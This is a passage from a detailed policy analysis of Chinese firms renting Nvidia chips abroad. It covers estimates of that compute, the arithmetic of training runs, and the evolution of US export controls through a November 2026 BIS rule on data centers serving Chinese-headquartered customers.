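ByteDance would find it hard to rent openly from an operator bound by such terms. It is less clear whether the terms forbid it, because BIS keeps individual licenses confidential. The three companies might also have access to older chips or use smaller operators, so their advanced computing power in the Gulf cannot be assumed to be zero.

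### Renting inside the United States

The evidence on the United States is older. The most specific is still The Information's report that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle. Tan thinks Chinese companies are probably renting chips in the United States, but finds much less information about this than about renting in Southeast Asia.

BIS can use export licenses to restrict rentals of chips abroad, but not these rentals, because a server shipped from Nvidia to an Oracle site in Texas doesn't need a license. The Remote Access Security Act would change this by defining remote access as a kind of export, wherever the chip is. BIS could then require cloud companies in the United States and abroad to verify their users, and penalize those that didn't. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate.

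In January 2024, BIS also proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. The rule would mostly have created records, so ByteDance could have kept renting from Oracle under its own name, but the government would have had a better idea of how much computing power it rented.

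Tan's guess that Chinese companies rent chips outside the United States to avoid American intelligence gathering is reasonable, but Tencent's plan to rent from Oracle in Southeast Asia only partly fits it. The chips would have been outside the country, but Tencent would have handed its work to an American company, which is also subject to US intelligence law. Tencent might equally have wanted to be near customers in the region, or feared that Congress would end rentals inside the United States first.

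TikTok's US restructuring in January 2026 changed who uses some of these machines. A new joint venture took over American users' data and their recommendation system, which it retrains in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance kept 19.9%, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took 15% each. The venture has its own American management and ByteDance is no longer its parent, so the chips used to recommend videos to Americans should no longer count as ByteDance's. The deal did not cover the chips that ByteDance rents to develop its own models, so a report of heavy spending on Oracle's cloud "for TikTok" could now refer to chips used by either company.

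Alibaba and Tencent both sell ordinary cloud services from data centers in California and Virginia. Nvidia could have supplied those sites with advanced chips without a license, but The Information reported only talks about such plans, which are weak evidence that any chips were installed.

### Records that would settle it

Serial numbers would be the best evidence of where Megaspeed's chips went. Investigators could check the numbers in the suppliers' shipping records against the machines in each data center, and any missing machines would need an explanation. Singapore's police want information from Supermicro, an American server maker, and say they have received little despite asking the US authorities for help since July 2025. They also need records from the countries where the servers ended up.

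To learn who used the chips, investigators would need the operators' billing records and access logs, along with Apex's contracts and bank transfers. Oracle's customer accounts would show who used them in the United States, and the license conditions in the Gulf would show whether a Chinese customer was allowed. The shipping records may come out first because a US court can order Supermicro and Aivres, which are American companies, to produce documents, while operators abroad hold most of the access logs.

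## How much computing power this is and what it could train

The 36,000 B200 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia could do as much arithmetic as about 82,000 H100s. Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in all of 2026, according to an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that David Feith of the Hudson Institute gave the Senate. A B300 is about as fast as a B200 on 16-bit numbers, so this one cluster would match between a fifth and three fifths of Huawei's output for the year.

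The total that Chinese companies rent is much harder to estimate. The highest published figure is more than ten times the lowest.

### Estimates of the total

In October 2026 IFP estimated that chips in overseas data centers could provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Wall Street Journal gave a lower figure, "as much as a quarter", quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because IFP made its forecast before BIS restricted the rentals, while the newspaper was describing the access Chinese companies had when the rule appeared. Neither news story gives an error range.

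The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria wrote for the ChinaTalk newsletter in spring 2026. He added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made and rented, and converted each type into H100-equivalents by its speed on 8-bit numbers.

| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
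| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on reported projects |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

For the smuggled and rented chips, Zakaria gave each uncertain input a range of plausible values, had a computer draw from those ranges at random many times, and took the middle of the resulting totals. The inputs for rentals included reported projects of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, tender documents, and a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The range of totals therefore reflects his judgment about the inputs, and a bad guess about the multiplier would shift the whole range.

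Rented chips make up 36% of Zakaria's total. If the number of chips inside China is held at its central estimate, the share is 25% with the low figure for rentals and 50% with the high one. The Journal's figure of a quarter and IFP's figure of a third both fall within that range.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King estimates that Chinese customers rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. She thinks the truth is probably near the lower bound, which comes from reported deals. The upper bound is everything on the market that a Chinese customer could conceivably rent. To calculate it, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that rent out no computing power left about 16 million. Removing what American AI laboratories use left about 11 million, and sorting through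 smaller buyers reduced that to 9 million.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, allows a rough check on IFP's figure of one third. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. In 2027 the American total would be seven times the Chinese total if Washington let Chinese companies rent through American cloud companies, and 12 times if it stopped unapproved rentals, smuggling and H200 sales. If the American total is about the same in both cases, the stricter policy would leave Chinese firms with about 40% less computing power. Stopping rentals alone would remove less than that, so a third is plausible.

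ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, relayed a forecast that Chinese companies will be renting 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. This is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If 2.8 million were a third of the total, Chinese companies would also have 5.6 million in China, about three times what Zakaria counted. Chinese chipmaking, legal imports and smuggling would all have to grow very fast to reach that number, so the two forecasts are probably based on different totals.

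### Why the estimates differ

The largest uncertainty in Zakaria's estimate of one million H100-equivalents is a single ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor. The deals for which the press has reported chip counts total far less than his estimate. ByteDance's plans in Malaysia and Indonesia, its chips in Norway, and Tencent's deals with Datasection and Nscale add up to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. All of Megaspeed's reported imports add perhaps 200,000 more.

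DayOne's Nusajaya campus, estimated at 584,000 H100-equivalents, could supply most of the rest. It is also in Johor, and Oracle and ByteDance are both DayOne customers, so it may be the site of the cluster Zakaria meant. A total near one million is easy to believe if ByteDance uses most of that campus. Otherwise, the total depends heavily on undocumented rentals.

Zakaria and King also combine chips already in use with chips expected later. Zakaria counted the "possible compute" at each project and cited the Aolani plan, which was still incomplete in September. King described computing power that China "is renting, or will be renting" in Malaysia. Their totals may be closer to what Chinese companies had arranged in early 2026 than to what the companies were using.

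Overseas data centers have room for a million H100-equivalents. That many would be about 450,000 B200s, which would need some 750 megawatts before cooling. Customers had contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts of data center capacity in Johor alone, according to Structure Research figures cited in Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). Much of that capacity serves customers other than ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent or runs ordinary servers, and some is still unbuilt.

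The rented share also depends on how many chips Chinese companies hold at home, and the estimate of smuggling affects that number most. According to Epoch AI, indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million legal and domestic H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling, including undetected cases, is 660,000. That would bring the total inside China to nearly 1.9 million, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million. With Zakaria's figure for rentals, the rented share would be about 41% at the low end of Epoch's range for smuggling (290,000) and 27% at the high end (1.6 million).

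An official Chinese figure is similar. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, according to which the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones.

In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated demand instead of supply and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because his result depends heavily on a guess. Corvino calculated that Chinese companies need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously for inference. He assumed that deployed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000, and added 128,000 for training. He then divided the total, about 558,000, by 20%,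 his guess at the share of the whole Chinese stock that is working at any moment. A guess of 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million.

The division also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes an allowance for idle chips. Dividing only the number of chips in use, about 270,000 on average by his figures, by 20% would give roughly 1.4 million. Corvino also describes the stock as chips China has purchased, but a third of Zakaria's 2.8 million are rented.

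H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure. Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. He counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77 of an H100, while Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950, Huawei's newer and most powerful chip, at roughly half an H100. The chips handle different number formats, which may explain the discrepancy. But if the 910C also counted as half an H100, the total for Chinese-made chips would fall by about 170,000 H100-equivalents.

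Zakaria adds that nobody has established how well Chinese chips perform in practice. A count in H100-equivalents therefore probably understates how useful the chips inside China are for inference and overstates how useful they are for training. Many of the rented chips are Blackwells, which work well for both, so rentals probably matter more for training than their share of the total suggests.

Electricity is an even worse guide to the balance of computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ 15-fold. Its own count, which includes data centers of every kind, is more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. The United States therefore has a little over twice China's data center capacity, but six or seven times its computing power by Rhodium's estimates, so China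 is much shorter of AI chips than of buildings to put them in.

### From chips to a training run

Four numbers give the size of a training run:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

For 36,000 B200s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak:

36,000 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5×10^26 FLOP

Nvidia lists a server with eight B200s at a peak of 36 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, or 4.5 per chip, but that assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Ordinary training can't use this shortcut, so the relevant peak is half that, or 2.25×10^15 operations per second per chip. Nvidia rates the same chips slightly higher in its 72-chip racks, at 2.5×10^15 each. Tom's Hardware reports that the Malaysian plan is for these racks, and using the higher rating would raise the result to about 2.8×10^26 operations.

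No cluster runs at its peak speed for long, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some fail. Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of peak when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024, so 40% is realistic for a well-run cluster. A team using new hardware for the first time might do worse. Ninety days is a convenient length for a large run, and doubling the time doubles the total computation.

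The same calculation for 15,000 chips, about the number planned for Tencent through Datasection, gives 1.0×10^26 FLOP. Datasection's switch to B300s does not change this figure, since their main advantages are larger memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

| Assumptions, for 90 days | 36,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% of peak | 2.5×10^26 | 1.0×10^26 |
| 16-bit numbers, 30% of peak | 1.9×10^26 | 0.8×10^26 |
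| 16-bit numbers, 40% of peak, half the chips | 1.3×10^26 | 0.5×10^26 |
| 16-bit numbers, 30% of peak, half the chips | 0.9×10^26 | 0.4×10^26 |
| 8-bit numbers, 40% of peak | 5.0×10^26 | 2.1×10^26 |
| 8-bit numbers, 30% of peak | 3.8×10^26 | 1.6×10^26 |

Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the chips' peak speed but rarely doubles the actual training speed, because developers keep some sensitive calculations at higher precision and the network between the chips gets no faster. Training therefore usually reaches a smaller share of the peak, so the 30% row is probably the more realistic of the two for 8-bit training. Each of these changes alters the result by at most about a factor of three, which is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the chips are there at all.

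### Compared with actual training runs

DeepSeek disclosed that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the run used about 4×10^24 FLOP. The 36,000 B200s could repeat it in about a day and a half. A cluster at the November 2026 rule's threshold, about 760 H100s, could do it in five months.

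V3 dates from late 2024, and Chinese developers have since trained much larger models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Caijing. A common approximation of the number of operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. Models like K3 use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so estimating the computing power used to train K3 would require knowing that smaller number and the length of the training text.

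Moonshot's earlier K2 used about 3% of its parameters for each token. If K3 uses the same share and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the first and largest stage of training would have taken about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, which 36,000 B200s could do in less than a week. Both assumptions are guesses, and the true amount of computation could easily be several times higher.

The 2,300 Blackwells that INF Tech reportedly used in Indonesia could also perform about 1.6×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, four times as much as DeepSeek's run. A Chinese developer with good methods could train a strong model from scratch on a cluster of that size if it had the whole cluster for several months. Tan judges the cluster far too small to train a new frontier model, which is right if that means a model like the largest American ones.

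American training runs are much larger, though outsiders have to estimate the size of most of them. Epoch AI put Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The planned Malaysian cluster would need about six months to match that with 16-bit numbers, or three if 8-bit training doubled the speed. It could therefore train a model on the scale of the largest known American runs of 2025, but American companies have added a great deal of capacity since then. According to Epoch AI, xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A 90-day run using all of them would reach 2×10^27 FLOP, eight times what the Malaysian cluster's 36,000 B200s would do in the same time.

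The gap in electricity is wider. Including cooling, ByteDance's Malaysian cluster might draw 75 megawatts, and the 15,000 chips planned for Tencent might draw 35. Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest American sites, is designed for about 1.2 gigawatts, 16 times what the Malaysian cluster would need. A company with a site like that can run several experiments at once, each using as much computing power as the whole Malaysian cluster has.

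A larger rental would narrow the difference. Tencent planned to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle before the deal collapsed. In 90 days, those chips could have performed about 3×10^26 FLOP if they were H100s, or 7×10^26 if they were B200s. The whole Nusajaya campus could perform about 1.8×10^27 in the same time. If ByteDance has most of that campus, it has access to a site on the scale of American ones.

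The rented Aolani cluster alone could add noticeably to the computing power China uses to train AI. Corvino estimated that all Chinese AI training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year, and the cluster's 36,000 B200s would supply the equivalent of about 177 million in 90 days. His estimate is probably too low for late 2026 because he scaled it up from DeepSeek's V3 run.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

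The formula covers only one successful run. Before that run, engineers try designs and mixtures of data on small models, scale up the promising ones, and sometimes abandon a large run partway through. DeepSeek's disclosed hours include none of this research. Corvino multiplied those hours by 1.5 because he suspects that Chinese laboratories understate how much computing they use, and then made further allowances for experiments and failed runs.

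A company with 36,000 chips for a year would probably spend much of that time on experiments. Those experiments may be the main benefit of a large cluster if the final training run takes only days or weeks. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the related point that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more than any single training run.

Developers also use reinforcement learning after the first stage of training. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful approaches more likely. xAI said it did this for Grok 4 at about the same scale as the first stage. Most of the work is generating attempts, which is a form of inference and usually runs well below 40% of the chips' peak performance. But this work is easier to spread across data centers. A data center in Indonesia can generate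 attempts and send the text to Malaysia, where a tightly linked cluster updates the weights and sends back a new copy.

Serving users takes chips away from training. ByteDance reportedly wants the Malaysian cluster partly for its customers outside China, and if it used half the chips for them, the 90-day total would fall to 1.3×10^26. The number of users is a poor guide to how many chips they need. Corvino estimates that 300 million people who ask a few short questions a day need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents, while businesses that use models through automated connections need about 50,000. The split could also change by the hour, since a company can train at night on chips that serve users during the day, though with some loss of efficiency.

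The formula also treats the chips as one machine, which is accurate only if they are in the same place. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters at two sites. After every step, each site has about two terabytes of corrections to send to the other. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second, a fast connection between data centers, that takes 40 seconds. This is often longer than the step itself, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

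Researchers have found ways around this. In one method, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results, which cuts the traffic several hundredfold but can make the model learn a little less from the same amount of computing. According to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, the importance of scattered rentals depends on whether a company can pool them into enough computing power for frontier training. If ByteDance can, it makes sense to add up its chips in different countries. Otherwise, its largest single site is the better measure of what it can train in one run.

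Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in the connection to China. That seems wrong for a single large cluster, since its chips mostly exchange data with each other rather than with China. A reader commenting on his article made the same objection and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. Zakaria's doubt makes more sense for a single training run on all million H100-equivalents, which nobody could do.

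A contract may also cover only part of a cluster. Aolani said ByteDance would be one of many customers, so ByteDance may never have had access to all 36,000 chips at once. Chips also arrive in batches. A customer that receives 3,000 a month until it has 36,000 can use an average of 18,000 over the first year.

### What would settle where a model was trained

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on X that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied the next day that China's AI progress came from self-reliance and openness. He didn't address the Thai cluster in the remarks quoted by Caijing. Kratsios may have had intelligence that he couldn't publish, but his post alone doesn't establish where Moonshot trained the model.

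A model's size usually doesn't show whether it was trained in China or overseas. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 34,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, which is less than 2% of the total Zakaria counted inside China. Several Chinese companies could probably assemble that much at home, though not always from chips that work well together. Outsiders could rule out domestic training based on size alone only if the model were far larger.

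A detailed statement by the developer would be better evidence. DeepSeek disclosed the chip and the number of GPU hours it used to train V3. A similar disclosure naming GB300s would almost settle whether a model was trained abroad, since US rules prohibit sales of that chip to Chinese companies, though the chips could have been smuggled into China. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was less specific when he told investors in November that the new US rule would probably affect the training timelines of its next models, according to ABC News. His statement is good evidence that Tencent was counting on chips abroad for training, but he didn't name a site or a model.

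The operator's records could also reveal a large training run, because thousands of chips work on one job for weeks, with steady power use and regular pauses to save the weights. If such a job ended shortly before a company released a model, the timing would suggest that the job trained that model. To confirm this, an investigator would need to compare the saved weights, or digital fingerprints of them, with the developer's files. If the model has open weights, anyone can fingerprint the published version. But that fingerprint would rarely match a file from the first stage of training, because developers keep changing the weights afterwards, so the investigator would also need the versions in between.

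With two successive versions of a model and the data used between them, an auditor could repeat that part of the training and check whether the first version turns into the second. A match would confirm the developer's account of how it made the model, but the auditor would still need the operator's logs to determine where the training took place. A company could also split the work between countries, running the first stage in Malaysia, doing the reinforcement learning in China and generating some of the practice attempts in Indonesia.

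## What US law allowed and what the November 2026 rule changes

Before 19 November 2026, Nvidia and the operators understood US law to require a license for a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia to buy even one advanced chip, but to let a Malaysian operator rent thousands of them to ByteDance without a license. BIS now disputes part of that interpretation.

The table shows how the law treated both transactions as it changed. The last column gives the operators' understanding and excludes weapons work, which had its own rules.

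| From | A ByteDance subsidiary buys advanced chips in Malaysia | A Malaysian operator rents them to ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No license | No license |
| 17 November 2023 | License | No license |
| January 2025 | License | The operator would have needed permission to import the chips, but BIS never enforced this |
| 13 May 2025 | License, though some exporters doubted it | No license, unless the parties knew of a military-intelligence use |
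| 15 January 2026 | License, which BIS presumes it will refuse | No change |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms the license requirement | No change |
| 19 November 2026 | License for any quantity | License above 12 million TPP, and another to bring new chips into Malaysia |

### Why renting out a computer was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that they did not. It reasoned that exporting means sending goods, software or technology, and that a company providing computing power sends its customer none of these. The customer supplies the data and gets results back. BIS said the provider isn't the exporter of those results either, because the customer gets the main benefit from sending them abroad. It added that the provider doesn't have to ask about its customers' nationality.

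The opinion had limits. Giving a foreign customer software or technical instructions that aren't publicly available counts as an export. Americans also may not provide computing power if they know it will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

BIS also based its answer on the facts in the company's letter and warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The letter described a service in which many customers shared a pool of machines and the provider couldn't see which programs they ran. Leasing a whole cluster to one named company for several years is a different business, but BIS's main reason applies there too, because the operator sends the customer no hardware.

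BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to software that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading it. It concluded that this use does not export the software, even when the user is a foreign government, but might export technology. The letter doesn't discuss renting chips, so it supports the rentals only indirectly. The law firm Wiley treats the two opinions as a consistent position. Its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that US export controls did not previously stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would have required a license.

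In October 2022, BIS restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a ByteDance subsidiary could still have bought H100s for a data center in Malaysia. BIS ended such purchases with the headquarters test on 17 November 2023. The test didn't affect renting chips from an independent operator.

The test leaves the status of some companies unclear. Exporters asked in 2023 whether a company could have more than one "ultimate parent company". The answer makes no difference to a subsidiary that ByteDance owns outright, but it could decide the status of an operator that a Chinese and a Malaysian company own equally. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) points out that BIS has not answered. BIS added to the doubt in May 2026 by using the plural, "ultimate parent companies".

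### The rule that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted the rentals indirectly. It sorted countries into three tiers and required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for the closest American allies and a presumption of approval for the middle group. One of its aims was to limit China's use of offshore data centers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). An operator in a middle-tier country such as Malaysia would have had to deal with BIS before importing a large cluster, and BIS could have asked who would use it.

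Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The decision kept the rentals outside the licensing system but caused confusion about purchases. The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from § 744.23 of the export regulations to § 742.6, as part of the new worldwide requirement. Exporters therefore wondered whether BIS had suspended the older test along with the rule that now contained it, as Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* recounts.

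On the same day, BIS published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, which is the closest it came to restricting rentals before November 2026. BIS (2025) listed three activities that might need a license:

- Supplying advanced chips to a data center company that will use them to train models for a Chinese-headquartered customer.
- Putting chips that a data center already holds to that use.
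- Helping with such training in any way as a US person, a category that includes American companies.

In each case the license requirement applied only if the party knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under this statement, an operator renting chips to ByteDance for video generation or chatbots therefore needed no license. But BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that might support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* that BIS had separately warned of consequences for letting American chips train or run Chinese models. On this reading, after May 2025 an operator could lawfully rent chips to ByteDance and still lose its access to American chips.

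In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded that BIS had not yet given Congress the notices needed to put its policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule into effect. Baker McKenzie sees this as a procedural defect that changed little for exporters. But the written regulations contained a worldwide license requirement until BIS formally removed it in November 2026, and for 18 months companies relied on BIS's promise not to enforce it.

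### Two changes in January 2026

The H200 rule of 15 January 2026 made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some chips, but only inside China. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such sales. The rule lets it consider applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. The H200 qualifies for this review with a TPP of about 15,800, but the B200, at about 36,000, does not. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to American customers.

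BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' units in other countries. As a result, ByteDance had a reasonable chance of getting a license for H200s in Beijing, where the US government was least able to check on them, but almost none for the same chips in Singapore.

The requirement to list remote Chinese users also covered users from seven other countries and territories, including Russia and Iran. But only applications to ship chips to China and Macau had to include this list. A Malaysian operator that bought B200s and rented them to ByteDance didn't file such an application, so it didn't have to list its users.

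In the same month, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle by statute the question BIS answered for itself in 2009. The bill would let BIS require a license when ByteDance rents chips, though BIS would still have to write the rules. It would not change the law on purchases by a subsidiary. The Senate had not passed the bill in June, when Feith urged the Banking Committee to act on it. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to start again, as they did after the 2024 version.

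### The guidance of 31 May 2026

At the end of May, BIS explained that its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered the headquarters test, because that 2023 requirement was older than the rule. A seller therefore needed a license to supply a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia throughout the year that exporters were unsure whether the test applied.

BIS let genuine ("bona fide") data center operators that otherwise followed the rules keep using, storing and servicing the chips "until further notice". Without this relief, an engineer who repaired an unlicensed server could have violated General Prohibition 10, which makes it an offense to deal knowingly in illegally exported goods. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) interprets the relief as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license.

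Baker McKenzie noted that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. A Malaysian company that bought chips for its own cloud business presumably counts, but it is unclear whether a ByteDance subsidiary running its own data center would. The guidance imposed no new requirement on rentals, but Baker McKenzie advised operators to check the May 2025 policy statement whenever they took on a client or added capacity.

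### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS attached the new requirement to the chips instead of overturning its 2009 opinion and declaring remote access an export. Under § 744.24, anyone who exports or re-exports a covered chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a license if they know it is going to a data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a "significant" amount of computing power. Renting out a small amount is still a service outside the export rules, and Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position considerably without fully reversing it.

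BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a regulation BIS must administer. The text calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term.

News reports have sometimes confused the customer's country with the data center's. The summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on sales to data centers in arms-embargoed nations, but those restrictions already existed. The new control applies to a data center in Japan or Norway if its customer is headquartered in China.

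The duty to apply for the license falls on whoever moves the chips or changes what they are for, not on ByteDance. The applicant is usually Nvidia, a server maker or the data center operator. The requirement covers Nvidia chips made in Taiwan because US export law reaches many foreign products made with American technology. Other parts of the export rules can exempt a foreign product with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster points out that suppliers can't use that exemption here. A server assembled in Taiwan stays under the rule because of the chips inside it.

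A supplier "knows" about a Chinese customer if it is aware of a high probability that there is one. Deliberately avoiding the question is no defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule covers indirect as well as direct access, so an intermediary gives little protection. If Datasection knew that a Chinese company was using the servers, it could not avoid the rule by pointing out that its contract is with a Tokyo firm, NowNaw Japan.

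The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose that Nvidia ships 5,000 B200s to an operator with only Indonesian customers, and a year later the operator offers them to ByteDance. Nvidia has done nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect this. But BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a license before it starts the service. The same applies to an operator that bought its chips secondhand.

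The new control on data centers exempts commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance could rent any number of chips to choose videos for TikTok without anyone needing a license under § 744.24. The operator might still need a license to bring the chips into the country. The exemption doesn't seem to cover purchases, so a ByteDance subsidiary buying the same chips for the same purpose would still face the headquarters test and a presumption of refusal.

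The rule is harder to apply to a cluster with mixed uses. If ByteDance rents 1,000 B200s and uses 700 to recommend videos and 300 to train Doubao, the training share alone is below the threshold. Whether the operator needs a license would then depend on whether the exempt chips count toward the total and how firmly the two uses are separated.

### The threshold in chips

With 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP converts into chips as follows:

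- **H100:** 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per chip, so the threshold is about 758 chips.
- **B200:** 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP per chip, so the threshold is about 333 chips.
- **ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster:** 36,000 chips × 36,000 TPP = 1,296,000,000 TPP, or 108 times the threshold.

(The number 36,000 appears twice in the last calculation by coincidence.) At the slightly higher speed that Nvidia lists for the B200 in 72-chip racks, the threshold falls to 300 chips, or just over four racks, and the Malaysian plan is 120 times that size.

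When a chip supports several number formats, the law uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The choice of format makes little difference for an H100 or a B200, but a B300 is much faster than a B200 on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the B300 at about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives each chip a TPP of about 54,000, so about 222 of them reach the threshold. The 5,080 B300s that Datasection ordered for Inzai would total about 23 times the threshold. Under the rule, a B300 counts for 1.5 times as much as a B200, though the two train a model at about the same speed with 16-bit numbers.

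ByteDance would have to spread 36,000 B200s over at least 109 separate data centers to keep each one under the threshold. BIS anticipated such splitting and therefore adds up the computing power of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition works fairly well for training, because the fast connections that training needs make the sites count as one.

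The rule works less well when the customer links the sites itself. ByteDance could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated operators and use its own software to send practice problems to all the sites and collect the answers. BIS could still argue that the sites are linked, but it would first have to find out about the arrangement and then show that an operator knew about it.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" with Chinese headquarters, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to such companies in the plural. If an operator rents 500 H100s to ByteDance and another 500 to Tencent, neither customer exceeds the threshold, but together they do. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as subjects for public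 comment. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

The November rule leaves renting chips easier than buying them. An operator can rent ByteDance 300 B200s without a license, but a seller needs a license to supply a ByteDance subsidiary with even one chip. BIS says it will decide on large rentals case by case, but it presumes that it will refuse a subsidiary's purchase.

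### Existing services and the five countries

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS says that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", but does not say in that passage that they will be fined or prosecuted. This fits its weak legal authority over a service that began before the rule.

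The second main change is that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. If rentals to Chinese companies moved to the Philippines, for example, BIS could extend the requirement there without redesigning the rule.

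An operator may need permission twice, once to bring in the chips and once to rent them to a Chinese company. Each requirement applies separately:

| Transaction | License to bring in the chips | License for the rental |
|---|---|---|
| Aolani adds B200s in Malaysia and rents 36,000 to ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| Aolani adds B200s in Malaysia for an American customer | Yes | No |
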